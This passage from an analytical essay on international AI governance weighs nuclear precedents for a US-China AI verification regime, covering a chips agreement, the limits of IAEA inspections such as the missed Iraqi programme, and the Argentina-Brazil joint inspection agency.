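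China would find the chips agreement especially hard to accept. Belfield presents it as an extension of the export controls that Beijing already considers illegitimate. Countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised them technology, so an AI version would have to offer China better chips in return for inspections. Washington might refuse for the same reasons that keep chips out of the present talks.

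The IAEA does not inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to it. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to inspect the leading countries, whereas the IAEA mainly inspects others. Even where the IAEA had full rights, it missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, because inspectors had concentrated on the sites that Iraq declared. Its members later agreed to give inspectors wider powers.

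The joint nuclear agency that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991, after both had enriched uranium in secret, is a smaller institution and a better model for two rivals. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA checks both. When Brazil wanted to hide the design of its centrifuges in 2004, it reached an arrangement that let inspectors track the uranium without seeing the whole machine. Neither country had built a bomb, though, and both had recently replaced military governments with civilian ones, so they had much less to give up than Washington and Beijing would.
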